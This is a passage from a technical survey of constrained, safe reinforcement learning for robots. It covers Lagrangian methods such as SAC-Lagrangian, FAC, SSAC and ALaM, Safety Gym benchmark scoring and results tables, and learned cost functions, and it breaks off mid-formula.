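V_c^π(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s under policy π. When this cost must stay within the limit in every state, the low cost of open layouts no longer offsets the high cost of crowded ones. A single episode can still exceed a positive limit by chance, because V_c^π(s) is an expectation. If the limit is zero, the robot has no chance of doing anything unsafe, because costs are never negative.

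### A walking robot with a limit on tilt

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, to which Yang and colleagues trace SAC-Lagrangian, Ha and colleagues limited how far the torso of their Minitaur, a 7 kg robot about 60 cm long, may tilt at each time step:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_t)] \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad f(s) = \min\big(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\big).$$

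The function f measures how much room is left before the torso reaches a limit. Because f is positive when the robot is safe, the actor's objective adds λ times the safety critic's prediction instead of subtracting it, and λ falls when f is positive on average over replayed steps.

This algorithm enforces a weaker constraint than the formula requires. Constraining each time step separately would take one multiplier per step, but the algorithm has only one λ per walking task, so it constrains only the average of f. An upright robot has f = 15°, and one that has pitched over by 90° has f = −75°. The average therefore stays positive as long as the robot spends less than a sixth of its steps pitched over and the rest upright.

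The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in 1.5 hours, taking about 60,000 steps in each direction. A scheduler chose whichever direction led back towards the centre of the 5 × 2 metre training area. Two of the three runs needed no human intervention, and the third needed two manual resets. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat with crevices, with 20 to 30 manual resets on these surfaces. A run without manual resets could still include falls, because a hand-designed controller stood the robot up again, taking more than 12 seconds each time.

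Ha and colleagues compared the number of falls only in simulation, with five seeds per method. The simulated robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk with their method, and more than 100 times with SAC without a safety term. SAC with a fixed penalty weight of 1 led to fewer falls than either, but a fixed weight of 100 was too high and reduced reward. The learned multiplier required no search for the right weight, although it did not give the fewest falls. On a real robot, each unsuccessful weight tried in that search could mean another training run with many falls.

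Forty falls may still be too many for expensive hardware. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes a later system that aims for no falls throughout training. It uses two policies, one that learns the task and one that takes over near unsafe states and returns the robot to safe ones. Safety then depends on switching policies in time as well as on what the first policy has learned.

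### One multiplier per state

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, replaces the single number λ with a network λ(s), which takes a state and returns the multiplier for that state. The Lagrangian becomes

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,V_r^{\pi}(s) - \lambda(s)\,\big(V_c^{\pi}(s) - d'\big)\big] .$$

Strictly, the Lagrangian should sum the constraint terms over all states, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. Taking an expectation instead weights each state's constraint by how often the robot starts there. This doesn't change which policies satisfy the constraints, because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number doesn't change whether it holds.

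Training follows the same primal-dual rule as before. The actor's loss uses λ(s) in place of λ, and the multiplier network's parameters ξ change by

$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\big(Q_c(s,a) - d'\big)\,\nabla_\xi \lambda_\xi(s)\big] .$$

FAC is built on SAC and draws these states from the replay buffer. The implementation in *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software library for safe driving, applies a softplus function to the network's output to keep every multiplier positive.

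Suppose for simplicity that the algorithm stores one multiplier for open layouts and one for crowded ones, measures cost per episode, and uses η = 0.001. The cost in crowded layouts is 20 over the limit of 25, so their multiplier rises by 0.02 per update. The cost in open layouts is 20 under the limit, so their multiplier stays at zero. The robot therefore becomes more careful only in crowded layouts, whereas a stricter limit on the average cost would penalise cost equally in both.

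Ma and colleagues also claim, under convexity assumptions, that the best policy under state-wise constraints earns at least as much reward as the best one under an average limit. This cannot hold in general. When the limit can be met from every starting state, any policy that does so also meets it on average, as the paper proves in another theorem. The average limit therefore allows every policy that the state-wise constraints allow, so its best return can't be lower. FAC got higher rewards than earlier methods in the paper's experiments, with fewer violations, but trained networks rarely reach the optimum of either problem.

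### Penalising danger before harm occurs

A cost of 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere penalises the robot only after it has entered the zone. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that this prevents perfect safety. Once a policy stops causing harm, it stops producing the costs from which it learned to avoid harm. A replay buffer should delay this problem, because it keeps records of past accidents for a while.

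Their algorithm, Safe Set Actor-Critic (SSAC), keeps SAC and the multiplier network but replaces the cost with the change in a safety index. For collisions, the index is

$$\phi(s) = \sigma + x_{\min}^{\,n} - x^{\,n} - k\,\dot{x} ,$$

where x is the distance to the obstacle, x_min the smallest safe distance, and ẋ the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot is approaching. The constants σ, n and k are positive. The index is high if the robot is close to the obstacle or approaching it fast.

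Each action has to satisfy

$$\phi(s') < \max\big(\phi(s) - \delta,\; 0\big) .$$

If the index is at or below zero, it must stay below zero. If it is well above zero, it must fall by more than δ per step.

Suppose σ = 0.3, n = 2, k = 1, x_min = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. A stationary robot 1 metre from an obstacle has an index of −0.45. If it is approaching at 0.6 metres per second, the index is 0.15, although the robot is still twice the minimum distance away. The index must then be below 0.10 at the next step. If the robot is then 0.98 metres away and has slowed to 0.5 metres per second, the index is 0.09 and the action was acceptable, but at its original speed the index would be 0.19, which violates the constraint.

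SSAC learns these changes without a model of the robot's physics. For each stored transition, it computes

$$q = \phi(s') - \max\big(\phi(s) - \delta,\; 0\big)$$

and trains a critic Q_φ(s, a) to predict q. The losses for this critic and the actor are

$$J_\phi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_\phi(s,a) - q\big)^2\Big], \qquad J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda(s)\,Q_\phi(s,a)\big] .$$

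The multiplier network maximises the mean of λ(s)Q_φ(s, a), so λ(s) rises where the policy's actions break the constraint and falls where they satisfy it.

Q_φ is a safety critic with a discount factor of zero. Its target contains no prediction for the next state, so errors cannot accumulate from state to state as they do in an ordinary safety critic. The index accounts for future danger by including the approach speed, so observations must contain the distance and speed of every relevant obstacle. One equation in the paper has φ(s) where it should have φ(s'), which would make the cost independent of the action, but the critic's loss has the correct form.

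Ma and colleagues prove that a robot never leaves the safe region if it starts there, the dynamics are deterministic, every state has an acceptable action, and the policy always satisfies the constraint. The trained policy may not satisfy the constraint exactly. The multiplier's loss also averages over the policy's random actions, so in a given state a very safe action can offset a slightly unsafe one.

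In four Safety Gym environments with the Point robot and five seeds each, SSAC's final policies had no violations. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization still had a few, even with a cost limit of zero. SSAC's reward was lower, partly because some competing policies drove straight through the hazards. SSAC also caused some violations early in training. In a simulated left turn at an intersection, about 0.5% of steps had a cost, which Ma and colleagues attribute to other cars hitting the controlled car after it had stopped. The study has no SAC-Lagrangian baseline, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the safety index from that of using SAC.

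### When no safe action exists

SSAC assumes that every state has an acceptable action, but in many real situations there isn't one. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from an obstacle that it can't steer around, it will crash under any policy, so its state is called infeasible.

In an infeasible state, the cost exceeds the limit under every policy, so every update raises λ(s). If the smallest possible excess is m, a multiplier stored separately for that state is at least ηkm after k updates, so it grows without bound. FAC uses the multipliers to classify states. A multiplier of zero means that the cost is below the limit, a finite positive one means that the cost is exactly at the limit, and one that keeps growing means that the state is infeasible. In practice, the user has to choose a threshold above which a multiplier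 counts as infinite.

A large multiplier is only indirect evidence that a state is infeasible, because the policy may not have learned the safe action yet. An infeasible state that is rarely visited may still have a small multiplier. Very large multipliers can harm training, because the actor's loss then gives the most weight to states that no policy can make safe.

*Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the growing multipliers to improve the safety index. A poor index can assign a low value to states from which a collision is already unavoidable. For example, an index that measures only distance classifies a fast-approaching robot as safe until it is too late to brake. The paper's algorithm, FAC-SIS, therefore learns the index's constants σ, n and k during training.

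FAC-SIS caps λ(s) at a value λ_max, which has to be higher than the best multiplier in any state that has a safe action. At the optimum, complementary slackness makes the constraint term zero in all of those states. The Lagrangian, written as a loss, then reduces to

$$\lambda_{\max}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max(0,\,q(s))\big] + \text{constant},$$

where q(s) is the amount by which the best policy violates the constraint in state s. Adjusting the index to lower this loss reduces the violations that no policy can avoid. The policy must learn fastest, followed by the multipliers and then the index. The SSAC paper prints the order for the policy and the multipliers the wrong way round in its convergence assumptions, although its text describes it correctly.

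The experiments used six Safety Gym environments and five seeds. An index based only on distance had the worst safety record. A hand-designed index that included speed still allowed occasional violations with obstacles of size 0.30, while FAC-SIS reached zero violations in every environment. For a goal-reaching task, Ma and colleagues also numerically computed the set of states from which a collision can be avoided. The learned safe region lay inside this set, so it excluded every state where a collision was inevitable, but also some states that a better policy could have handled safely.

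### Why multiplier networks are unstable

A multiplier network has the same lag as a single λ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the network makes the resulting oscillations worse. They note that FAC's developers acknowledged the oscillations as a main limitation.

One reason is that all states share the network's parameters. Suppose a state inside a hazard zone is over its limit by 1, and a safe state nearby is under its limit by 0.1. With separate multipliers and η = 0.1, the first would rise by 0.1 and the second would fall by 0.01. In a network, a parameter change that raises one output by 1 might raise the other by 0.8. The changes are then

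$$0.1\,(1 - 0.8\times 0.1) = 0.092 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\,(0.8\times 1 - 0.1) = 0.07 .$$

The safe state's multiplier rises even though its constraint holds, so the robot becomes too cautious near the hazard.

Forgetting can cause the opposite error, where the multipliers near a hazard become too low. Once the policy avoids the hazard, new data contain fewer states near it. The multiplier network then trains mostly on safe states, and these updates can lower the multipliers that kept the robot away. The robot then returns to the hazard, and the multipliers have to rise again.

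### Adding a quadratic penalty and a regression target

The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), which Zhang and colleagues propose, changes both the policy's penalty and the way the network learns. Write F(s) for the expected discounted cost from state s minus the limit. The penalty gains the same kind of quadratic term as in CAL, but each state now has its own effective multiplier,

$$\tilde\lambda(s) = \max\big(0,\;\lambda(s) + b\,F(s)\big) ,$$

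where b is the weight of the quadratic term. The penalty can therefore respond to a change in predicted cost before the multiplier network has learned anything new.

The algorithm also adjusts b. It computes the root-mean-square violation over a batch, after raising any value below −λ(s)/b to that limit, and multiplies b by 1.01 whenever the result exceeds 1/b. The experiments cap b at 5 so that the gradients don't become too large.

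The second change is to train the network by regression. Instead of moving the parameters directly in the direction of the violation, ALaM first computes what each multiplier should become,

$$y(s) = \max\big(0,\;\lambda_{\text{old}}(s) + b\,F(s)\big),$$

and then minimises the mean of (λ(s) − y(s))². In the example with the hazard and its safe neighbour, the first regression step raises the neighbour's multiplier by mistake, just as gradient ascent does. But the neighbour's multiplier is then above its target, so later steps lower it again.

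This correction depends on holding the target fixed over several steps. The paper's practical loss uses the current network to compute the target. If the code recomputed the target after every step, each step would point in the same direction as gradient ascent wherever the target is positive. The published settings use five small steps for every 200 policy updates, which may also be too few for the network to get close to its target.

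### What the convergence proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge, in a weak sense, to an optimal multiplier function. They also prove that any limit of the sequence of policies, in the same sense, is feasible and globally optimal. The proof requires several strong assumptions:

- The expected return is a concave function of the policy, and the expected cost from every state is a convex one.
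- Return and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy.
- The networks can represent every function exactly, and each policy update finds the exact minimum.
- The dynamics and the policy are deterministic, whereas SAC's policy is random.

The convexity assumption fails in ordinary obstacle avoidance, because the average of a safe swerve left and a safe swerve right can lead straight into the hazard. Paternain and colleagues avoided this problem by working with occupancy measures. Zhang and colleagues assume convexity because, they explain, that approach is difficult to extend to infinitely many state-wise constraints.

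The proof also requires an optimal multiplier function to exist. This requirement excludes problems in which the robot can start in an infeasible state, because no finite multiplier is optimal there.

### SAC-ALaM in practice

SAC-ALaM combines ALaM with SAC. It has two reward critics and two cost critics, and it uses the higher of the two cost predictions to counter underestimation. For each state, it averages this prediction over five actions sampled from the policy.

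The theory sets the cost limit to zero, but the experiments allow a discounted cost of 0.1 from each state. Zhang and colleagues say this prevents overly conservative policies. The nonzero limit also lets multipliers fall, because with a limit of zero, F(s) could never be negative and the target y(s) would never be lower than the old multiplier. However, the relaxed constraint permits some harm, such as a 10% chance of one immediate unsafe step with no cost afterwards.

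SAC-ALaM was tested against SAC-Lagrangian, SAC with PID control, and FAC, among others, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 4 million steps and five seeds per method. It had the best overall combination of return and cost after the results were normalised for each task. SAC-Lagrangian and FAC oscillated strongly. PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the return.

The clearest evidence for the regression step comes from a version of SAC-ALaM that keeps the quadratic penalty but trains the multiplier network by gradient ascent. This version oscillated more than the full algorithm and did worse on both return and safety, so the quadratic penalty does not account for all of the improvement. The paper gives its performance results only as plots of average episode return and cost, which don't show how often the policy violated the limit in individual states.

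Maps of the learned multipliers give some information about individual states. In the Goal task, SAC-ALaM's multipliers were high inside obstacles and low in open areas. At higher speeds, they rose around obstacles, because the robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because a faster robot leaves sooner. This pattern was plausible even at speeds the robot rarely reached in training. FAC's multipliers became almost uniformly high at high speed, so they no longer distinguished dangerous places from safe ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using SAC-ALaM's multiplier network as a safety monitor, but they judged its warnings from these maps and did not measure how often it missed dangers or raised false alarms.

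## What the benchmarks found

A constrained agent can fail in three ways. Its final policy can exceed the cost limit, it can do a lot of harm while learning, or it can give up so much reward that it no longer performs its task. Ray and colleagues measured all three in their 2019 Safety Gym experiment, which used a cost limit of 25. Many later tests of SAC-Lagrangian use the same limit, although the 2019 experiment did not include SAC.

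### How the 2019 experiment scored an algorithm

Rewards and costs differ in size between environments, so Ray and colleagues compared every result with that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. For a run with return J_r, cost per episode J_c and cost rate ρ_c, the normalised return, violation and cost rate are

$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}} .$$

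Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 125, which is 100 over the limit. An agent with a return of 5 and a cost of 27.6 then has a normalised return of 0.25 and a normalised violation of 0.026. Any run within the limit has a violation of zero. Ray and colleagues scored each run before averaging, so a very safe run can't offset an unsafe one.

The return and the violation describe the policy at the end of training, while the cost rate covers all of training. Ray and colleagues call their use of the cost rate potentially controversial, since they could have used the total cost or only the cost above the limit. They prefer the rate because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It also includes costs below the limit, which they want because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average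 cost per training episode was within the limit of 25.

They also acknowledge two weaknesses. A run whose cost swings between extremes can have the same rate as a steady one, and averaging over a very long run can hide a dangerous start.

The benchmarks rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it, however high its return. Of two agents that meet the limit, one ranks higher if it has a better return or cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

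### Lagrangian methods against CPO

The table gives normalised return, violation and cost rate, averaged over three seeds per environment. Unconstrained PPO scores 1 on everything by definition.

| Algorithm | All 18 environments | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 / 0.026 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.054 / 0.28 | 0.37 / 0.004 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.021 / 0.22 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 / 0.018 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.014 / 0.27 | 0.37 / 0.022 / 0.24 | 0.05 / 0.019 / 0.28 |
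| CPO | 0.78 / 0.593 / 0.65 | 1.01 / 0.353 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.361 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 1.065 / 0.88 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 / 1.132 / 1.00 | 1.44 / 0.975 / 0.97 | 1.16 / 0.909 / 1.02 | 0.69 / 1.513 / 1.03 |

The Lagrangian methods cut PPO's violation by about 98% and its cost rate by three quarters, but they lost most of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) kept 78% of PPO's return and 59% of its violation, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods under Ray and colleagues' rule.

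Much of the lost return comes from Doggo, the quadruped robot. Unconstrained PPO taught it to walk and reach its goals, but PPO-Lagrangian had a return of zero, possibly because the penalty discouraged movement before the robot had learned to walk. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was close to the limit, which is easy to achieve when the robot doesn't pursue its goals. Without Doggo, the average return would be 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Crowded layouts also reduced the return. Between the easier and harder versions of the tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.35 to 0.13 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.51 to 0.15.

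These scores can't show how much of the lost return was avoidable, because PPO earned part of its return by driving through hazards. A fairer standard would be the best return possible within the limit. Spoor and colleagues later estimated this for PPO by training with many fixed multipliers.

CPO's violations were unexpected. At every update, CPO approximates how the return and the cost will change near the current policy, then solves for the best small step that respects the limit. Ray and colleagues think that errors in these approximations kept it from meeting the limit in nearly all of the environments, while the Lagrangian methods met it more or less reliably despite similar errors. They write that CPO's failures contradict the 2017 paper that introduced it, whose first author, Achiam, also co-wrote the 2019 paper. They infer that the Safety Gym environments are harder than the ones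 in the earlier tests.

The contradiction may have other causes. Ray and colleagues left out a learned failure predictor that the original paper used to shape CPO's costs. They also tuned every class of algorithm by hand to get reasonable performance, and they caution that the results don't show the best each can do.

Later tests of CPO gave conflicting results. On PointGoal1 in Safety-Gymnasium, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 19 for CPO, which is within the limit, but a return of only 2.9. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 25.7 on the same task and a cost of 47. The 2019 results were the reverse, with a higher return for CPO and a lower cost for the Lagrangian methods. A general ranking of CPO and Lagrangian methods is therefore weakly supported.

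### SAC-Lagrangian on Safety-Gymnasium

The most complete public results for SAC-Lagrangian are in OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page with tests of nine algorithms on ten tasks at a cost limit of 25. The table shows return and cost for five of the algorithms. In the first six tasks, robots walk or swim under a speed limit, and the other four are navigation tasks.

| Task | SAC, no constraint | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with PID | DDPG-Lagrangian | TD3-Lagrangian |
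|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,456 / 943 | 1,897 / 5.7 | 1,941 / 13.7 | 1,271 / 33.3 | 1,944 / 63.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,489 / 982 | 2,834 / 0.0 | 2,689 / 21.4 | 2,743 / 0.3 | 2,741 / 10.5 |
| Hopper | 3,538 / 975 | 963 / 20.2 | 813 / 92.2 | 1,093 / 15.0 | 929 / 40.7 |
| Humanoid | 6,040 / 41.4 | 5,940 / 17.6 | 6,107 / 6.2 | 2,060 / 19.7 | 5,752 / 10.7 |
| Swimmer | 46.4 / 41.0 | 11.0 / 22.7 | 7.5 / 7.8 | 13.2 / 28.3 | 15.6 / 13.3 |
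| Walker2d | 4,419 / 878 | 2,676 / 30.7 | 1,252 / 41.2 | 2,239 / 33.4 | 2,996 / 22.5 |
| CarCircle1 | 43.5 / 407 | 31.4 / 22.3 | 34.4 / 5.0 | 33.3 / 20.7 | 34.4 / 2.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 35.7 / 54.7 | 10.8 / 22.7 | 16.2 / 6.7 | 22.8 / 17.3 | 7.3 / 33.8 |
| PointCircle1 | 115 / 403 | 83.7 / 12.8 | 75.2 / 4.5 | 70.7 / 22.0 | 83.1 / 7.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 27.0 / 67.6 | 21.5 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 27.5 | 17.2 / 20.3 | 25.3 / 28.0 |

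SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit on nine of the ten tasks, more than any other constrained algorithm in the benchmark. DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC with PID control did so on seven, while TD3-Lagrangian and the PID versions of DDPG and TD3 did so on six. PID control gave SAC a higher return on only four tasks.

These averages can hide unsafe agents, however. On Swimmer, SAC-Lagrangian's cost had a mean of 22.7 and a standard deviation of 32.1, which three runs with costs of about 68, 0 and 0 would produce. The mean would then be within the limit even though one agent in three was far over it. Ray and colleagues' violation score would reveal this because it counts each run's excess separately. On Hopper, the mean of 20.2 and standard deviation of 28.5 fit the same pattern.

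SAC-Lagrangian kept about half of unconstrained SAC's return on average, ranging from 24% on Swimmer to 98% on Humanoid. Much of the loss on the speed-limited tasks is unavoidable. HalfCheetah's return is roughly the robot's forward speed summed over 1,000 steps, and *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) gives the speed limit as about 3.21, so a robot that always obeys the limit can get a return of at most about 3,210. SAC-Lagrangian's return of 2,834 was a quarter of unconstrained SAC's but 88% of that maximum. More of the loss was avoidable on CarGoal1, where SAC-Lagrangian kept 30% of the unconstrained return and DDPG-Lagrangian got twice SAC-Lagrangian's return at a lower safety cost.

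A low cost can also mean that the agent hasn't learned the task yet. OmniSafe's developers trained most of the speed-limited robots for 1 million steps. The off-policy methods had no violations on Humanoid after that many steps, but the developers suspected that the robot had not fully learned to run, so they report its results after 3 million steps instead. They also used 3 million steps for the four navigation tasks, where random layouts make it harder to learn accurate critics.

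### Different scores for the same baseline

New methods often use SAC-Lagrangian as a baseline, but its scores vary widely between papers. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, OmniSafe reports a return of 21.5 and a cost of 19.2, and Liu and colleagues report a return of 20.6 and a cost of 21.3. Both costs are within the limit. Tetteh and Fleming measured a higher return, 25.4, but a cost of 48, almost twice the limit. A new method could therefore look safer or less safe than SAC-Lagrangian, depending on which paper's figures are used.

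Liu and colleagues ran OmniSafe's own implementation with its default settings and the same numbers of steps, but still got different results on some tasks. Their results on Hopper and PointGoal1 are close to OmniSafe's, but their return was 34.8 on CarGoal1, compared with OmniSafe's 10.8, and 921 on Walker2d, compared with 2,676. The CarGoal1 difference may come partly from the robot's sensors, since Liu and colleagues use 90 lidar readings for each kind of object and OmniSafe's runs may have used fewer.

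With five random seeds, a single failed run can decide a comparison. Liu and colleagues report a mean cost of 195 for SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 389. Four agents with no cost and one that exceeded the speed limit almost all the time, at a cost of 976, would give nearly the same figures, though none of the five would have a cost near 195.

The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' comparison with their own algorithm, SAC-SGPC, which adds a second penalty to SAC-Lagrangian's actor loss. For each state, SAC-SGPC tries small random changes to the actor's action. If one reduces the predicted violation, SAC-SGPC pulls the policy towards the changed action, with a multiplier that can rise but never fall. SAC-SGPC's mean cost was within the limit on all eight tasks. SAC-Lagrangian's was within the limit on four and exceeded it by less than 2 on another two. On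 Walker2d, SAC-SGPC's return was three times SAC-Lagrangian's.

On PointGoal1, SAC-SGPC had a return of 25.6 and SAC-Lagrangian had 20.6. But SAC-Lagrangian's standard deviation was 10.3, as it would be if four agents had returns of about 25.8 and one had zero. The whole difference in return may come from one agent that failed to learn. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit to 15 and then to 5, SAC-SGPC's return fell below 20 with a standard deviation of about 10, so one of its agents probably failed too.

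Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how the uncertainty of such results depends on the number of seeds. CRAX is a suite of safety tasks that runs on graphics processors, which makes experiments quick to repeat. Confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the researchers chose ten for most of their experiments. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment, which is few by this standard, though averaging over 18 environments makes their overall scores more reliable.

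In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) found that the actor's learning rate can determine whether SAC-Lagrangian learns at all. On PointGoal1, raising it from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ reduced the return to about zero. They used the higher rate for the speed-limited robots, so a researcher who used one rate for every task could easily get a useless baseline.

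The other setting is a floor of zero on the safety critic's predictions. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the true discounted cost is always between 0 and 100. Without the floor, Simsir and colleagues saw predictions of about −800, and the run's return collapsed. Lower predicted cost always reduces the actor's loss, so the actor keeps moving towards actions whose predictions are impossibly low.

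Simsir and colleagues note that CAL's published navigation experiments used fixed layouts, so they had to retune CAL for their randomised Circle tasks. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with CVPO, another off-policy method, because its original experiments used environments that differ from the official versions.

Tetteh and Fleming test each final policy on 100 new layouts and always take the mean action. Simsir and colleagues report performance from the last ten logged points of training, when the policy is still exploring. The two methods could produce different scores for the same network.

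SAC-Lagrangian's results at one cost limit may not carry over to another. When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 15 to 5 on PointGoal1, the cost fell from 21.3 to 11.7 to 5.1, while the return fell only from 20.6 to 17.6. On Hopper, the cost rose from 17.1 to 22.6 to 32.7 as they lowered the limit through the same values, although a single bad seed may explain much of the increase.

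### Does off-policy learning make training safer?

The main argument for SAC-Lagrangian over PPO-Lagrangian is that it does less harm during training. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy*, Kuznetsov argues that off-policy algorithms suit safe reinforcement learning better because they need fewer training steps and so incur fewer safety penalties. He benchmarks six off-policy algorithms on 30 environments and reports that off-policy algorithms achieve better safety metrics than on-policy ones at the same level of performance.

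In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, the on-policy methods, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, train for 10 million steps, while the off-policy methods train for at most 3 million. An agent that exactly meets a cost limit of 25 per episode throughout training takes 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million and 75,000 in 3 million. An off-policy agent could therefore have more than three times the cost rate and still take no more unsafe steps in total. On PointGoal1, even unconstrained SAC would take only about 203,000 unsafe steps if its final cost of 67.6 per episode held for all 3 million steps. On CarCircle1, where its final cost is 407, it would take about 1.2 million, so the constraint is still needed in a short training run.

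Ray and colleagues' cost rate can't show this advantage, because two agents can both have a cost rate of 0.025 even if one trained ten times as long and did ten times the damage. The rate is fair for comparing algorithms that train for the same length of time, as in the 2019 experiment. The relevant figure for choosing between SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on a real robot is the total cost each incurs before its policy is good enough to use.

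Liu and colleagues trained CPO and CUP, which are both on-policy, for the same number of steps as the off-policy methods, so their experiments provide some evidence on how quickly each type of method learns. The table gives return and final cost.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 7.1 / 19.4 | 9.9 / 18.5 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 12.1 / 29.6 | 17.2 / 11.9 |
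| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 12.0 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 24.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 5,393 / 1.7 | 3,966 / 13.8 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,105 / 61.1 | 1,386 / 10.9 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 1,520 / 44.9 | 2,136 / 119 |
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,369 / 35.2 | 2,164 / 51.5 |

On the navigation tasks, SAC-Lagrangian had at least twice the return of either on-policy method, CPO or CUP, and its final cost was usually similar. CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so they would have needed more steps, and probably more unsafe ones, to catch up. SAC-Lagrangian's advantage was less consistent on the speed-limited robots. On Hopper, CUP did better in both return and cost. On Walker2d and Ant, the on-policy methods had higher returns, but they either exceeded the limit by more than SAC-Lagrangian did or exceeded it when SAC-Lagrangian did not.

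This comparison supports the claim that off-policy methods need fewer steps in navigation, but it only reports costs for the final policies. An off-policy agent could still behave more dangerously during training, for instance because its safety critic underestimates the cost. In Li and colleagues' intersection test, SAC-Lagrangian caused more than twice as many unsafe events during training as CAL. Both algorithms are off-policy, so the safety of training depends on more than the use of a replay buffer.

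The comparison in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* has a similar gap. Its algorithm, SL-SAC, reached high performance in fewer steps than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and its cost varied less around the limit. But SL-SAC has several additions that SAC-Lagrangian lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of off-policy learning.

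## Choosing the cost function and the limit

In Safety Gym's easier Goal task, hitting the vase adds nothing to the cost. An agent could therefore meet its limit of 25 and still hit the vase in every episode. These collisions would not affect λ, which depends only on the cost. The constraint could even make them more common if the way around a hazard zone leads through the vase.

### The objection that constraints only move the problem

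Ray and colleagues discuss a central criticism of constrained reinforcement learning, that constraints move the alignment problem without solving it. The alignment problem is how to make an agent behave as its user intends. In reinforcement learning, it mostly shows up as a reward function that seems correct but leads to unsafe behaviour. A CMDP still needs a reward function, and it adds a cost function that can be wrong in the same way.

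Ray and colleagues reply that nobody has to write the cost function by hand. Techniques that learn a reward from human data, such as people's choices between two behaviours, can also learn a cost. They add that a cost should transfer between tasks better than a reward does. A reward for assembling one product may be little help in assembling another, but a cost for hitting a human applies whatever the robot is building.

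The claim about transfer was a conjecture, and so were the claims that separate constraints make safety requirements easier to learn and lead agents to meet them more robustly. The 2019 experiments tested none of these claims because they used only hand-written costs.

There is now some evidence on whether learned constraints transfer. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learns a constraint with a four-legged Ant robot, then imposes it on a Point robot with a different reward and on an Ant with two disabled legs. Constraints from two simpler methods ruled out so many actions that the new agents earned less reward than one trained without constraints. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test with new agents trained by RCPO. Its learned cost did slightly better than one earlier method and far better than two others, in both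 reward and violations. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits demonstrations into a task reward and a constraint for reuse in new scenarios.

A learned constraint can therefore carry over to a new body or a new reward, at least in simulation. Testing the conjecture's other claim, that costs transfer better than rewards, would require transferring both to the same new tasks. Any mistakes in the constraint also transfer, such as leaving out the vase.

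### Costs that come too late

A cost function that covers every hazard can still be hard to learn from if its only values are 0 and 1. Such a cost gives no warning before harm occurs, and it stays at 0 once the robot behaves safely. Ma and colleagues designed SSAC to address this problem.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) shows how this limits PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in Safety Gym. Both algorithms reduced the average cost to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither eliminated violations with a limit of zero, even after training had converged. Negative limits, which no policy can meet, made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. CPO reached zero violations with a limit of −1 but lost much of its reward. A negative limit makes λ rise at every update, but λ only multiplies the cost signal, which is almost absent from a batch without unsafe steps.

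They then replaced the 0-or-1 cost with

$$c_t = \max\big(0,\; D(s_{t-1}) - D(s_t)\big),$$

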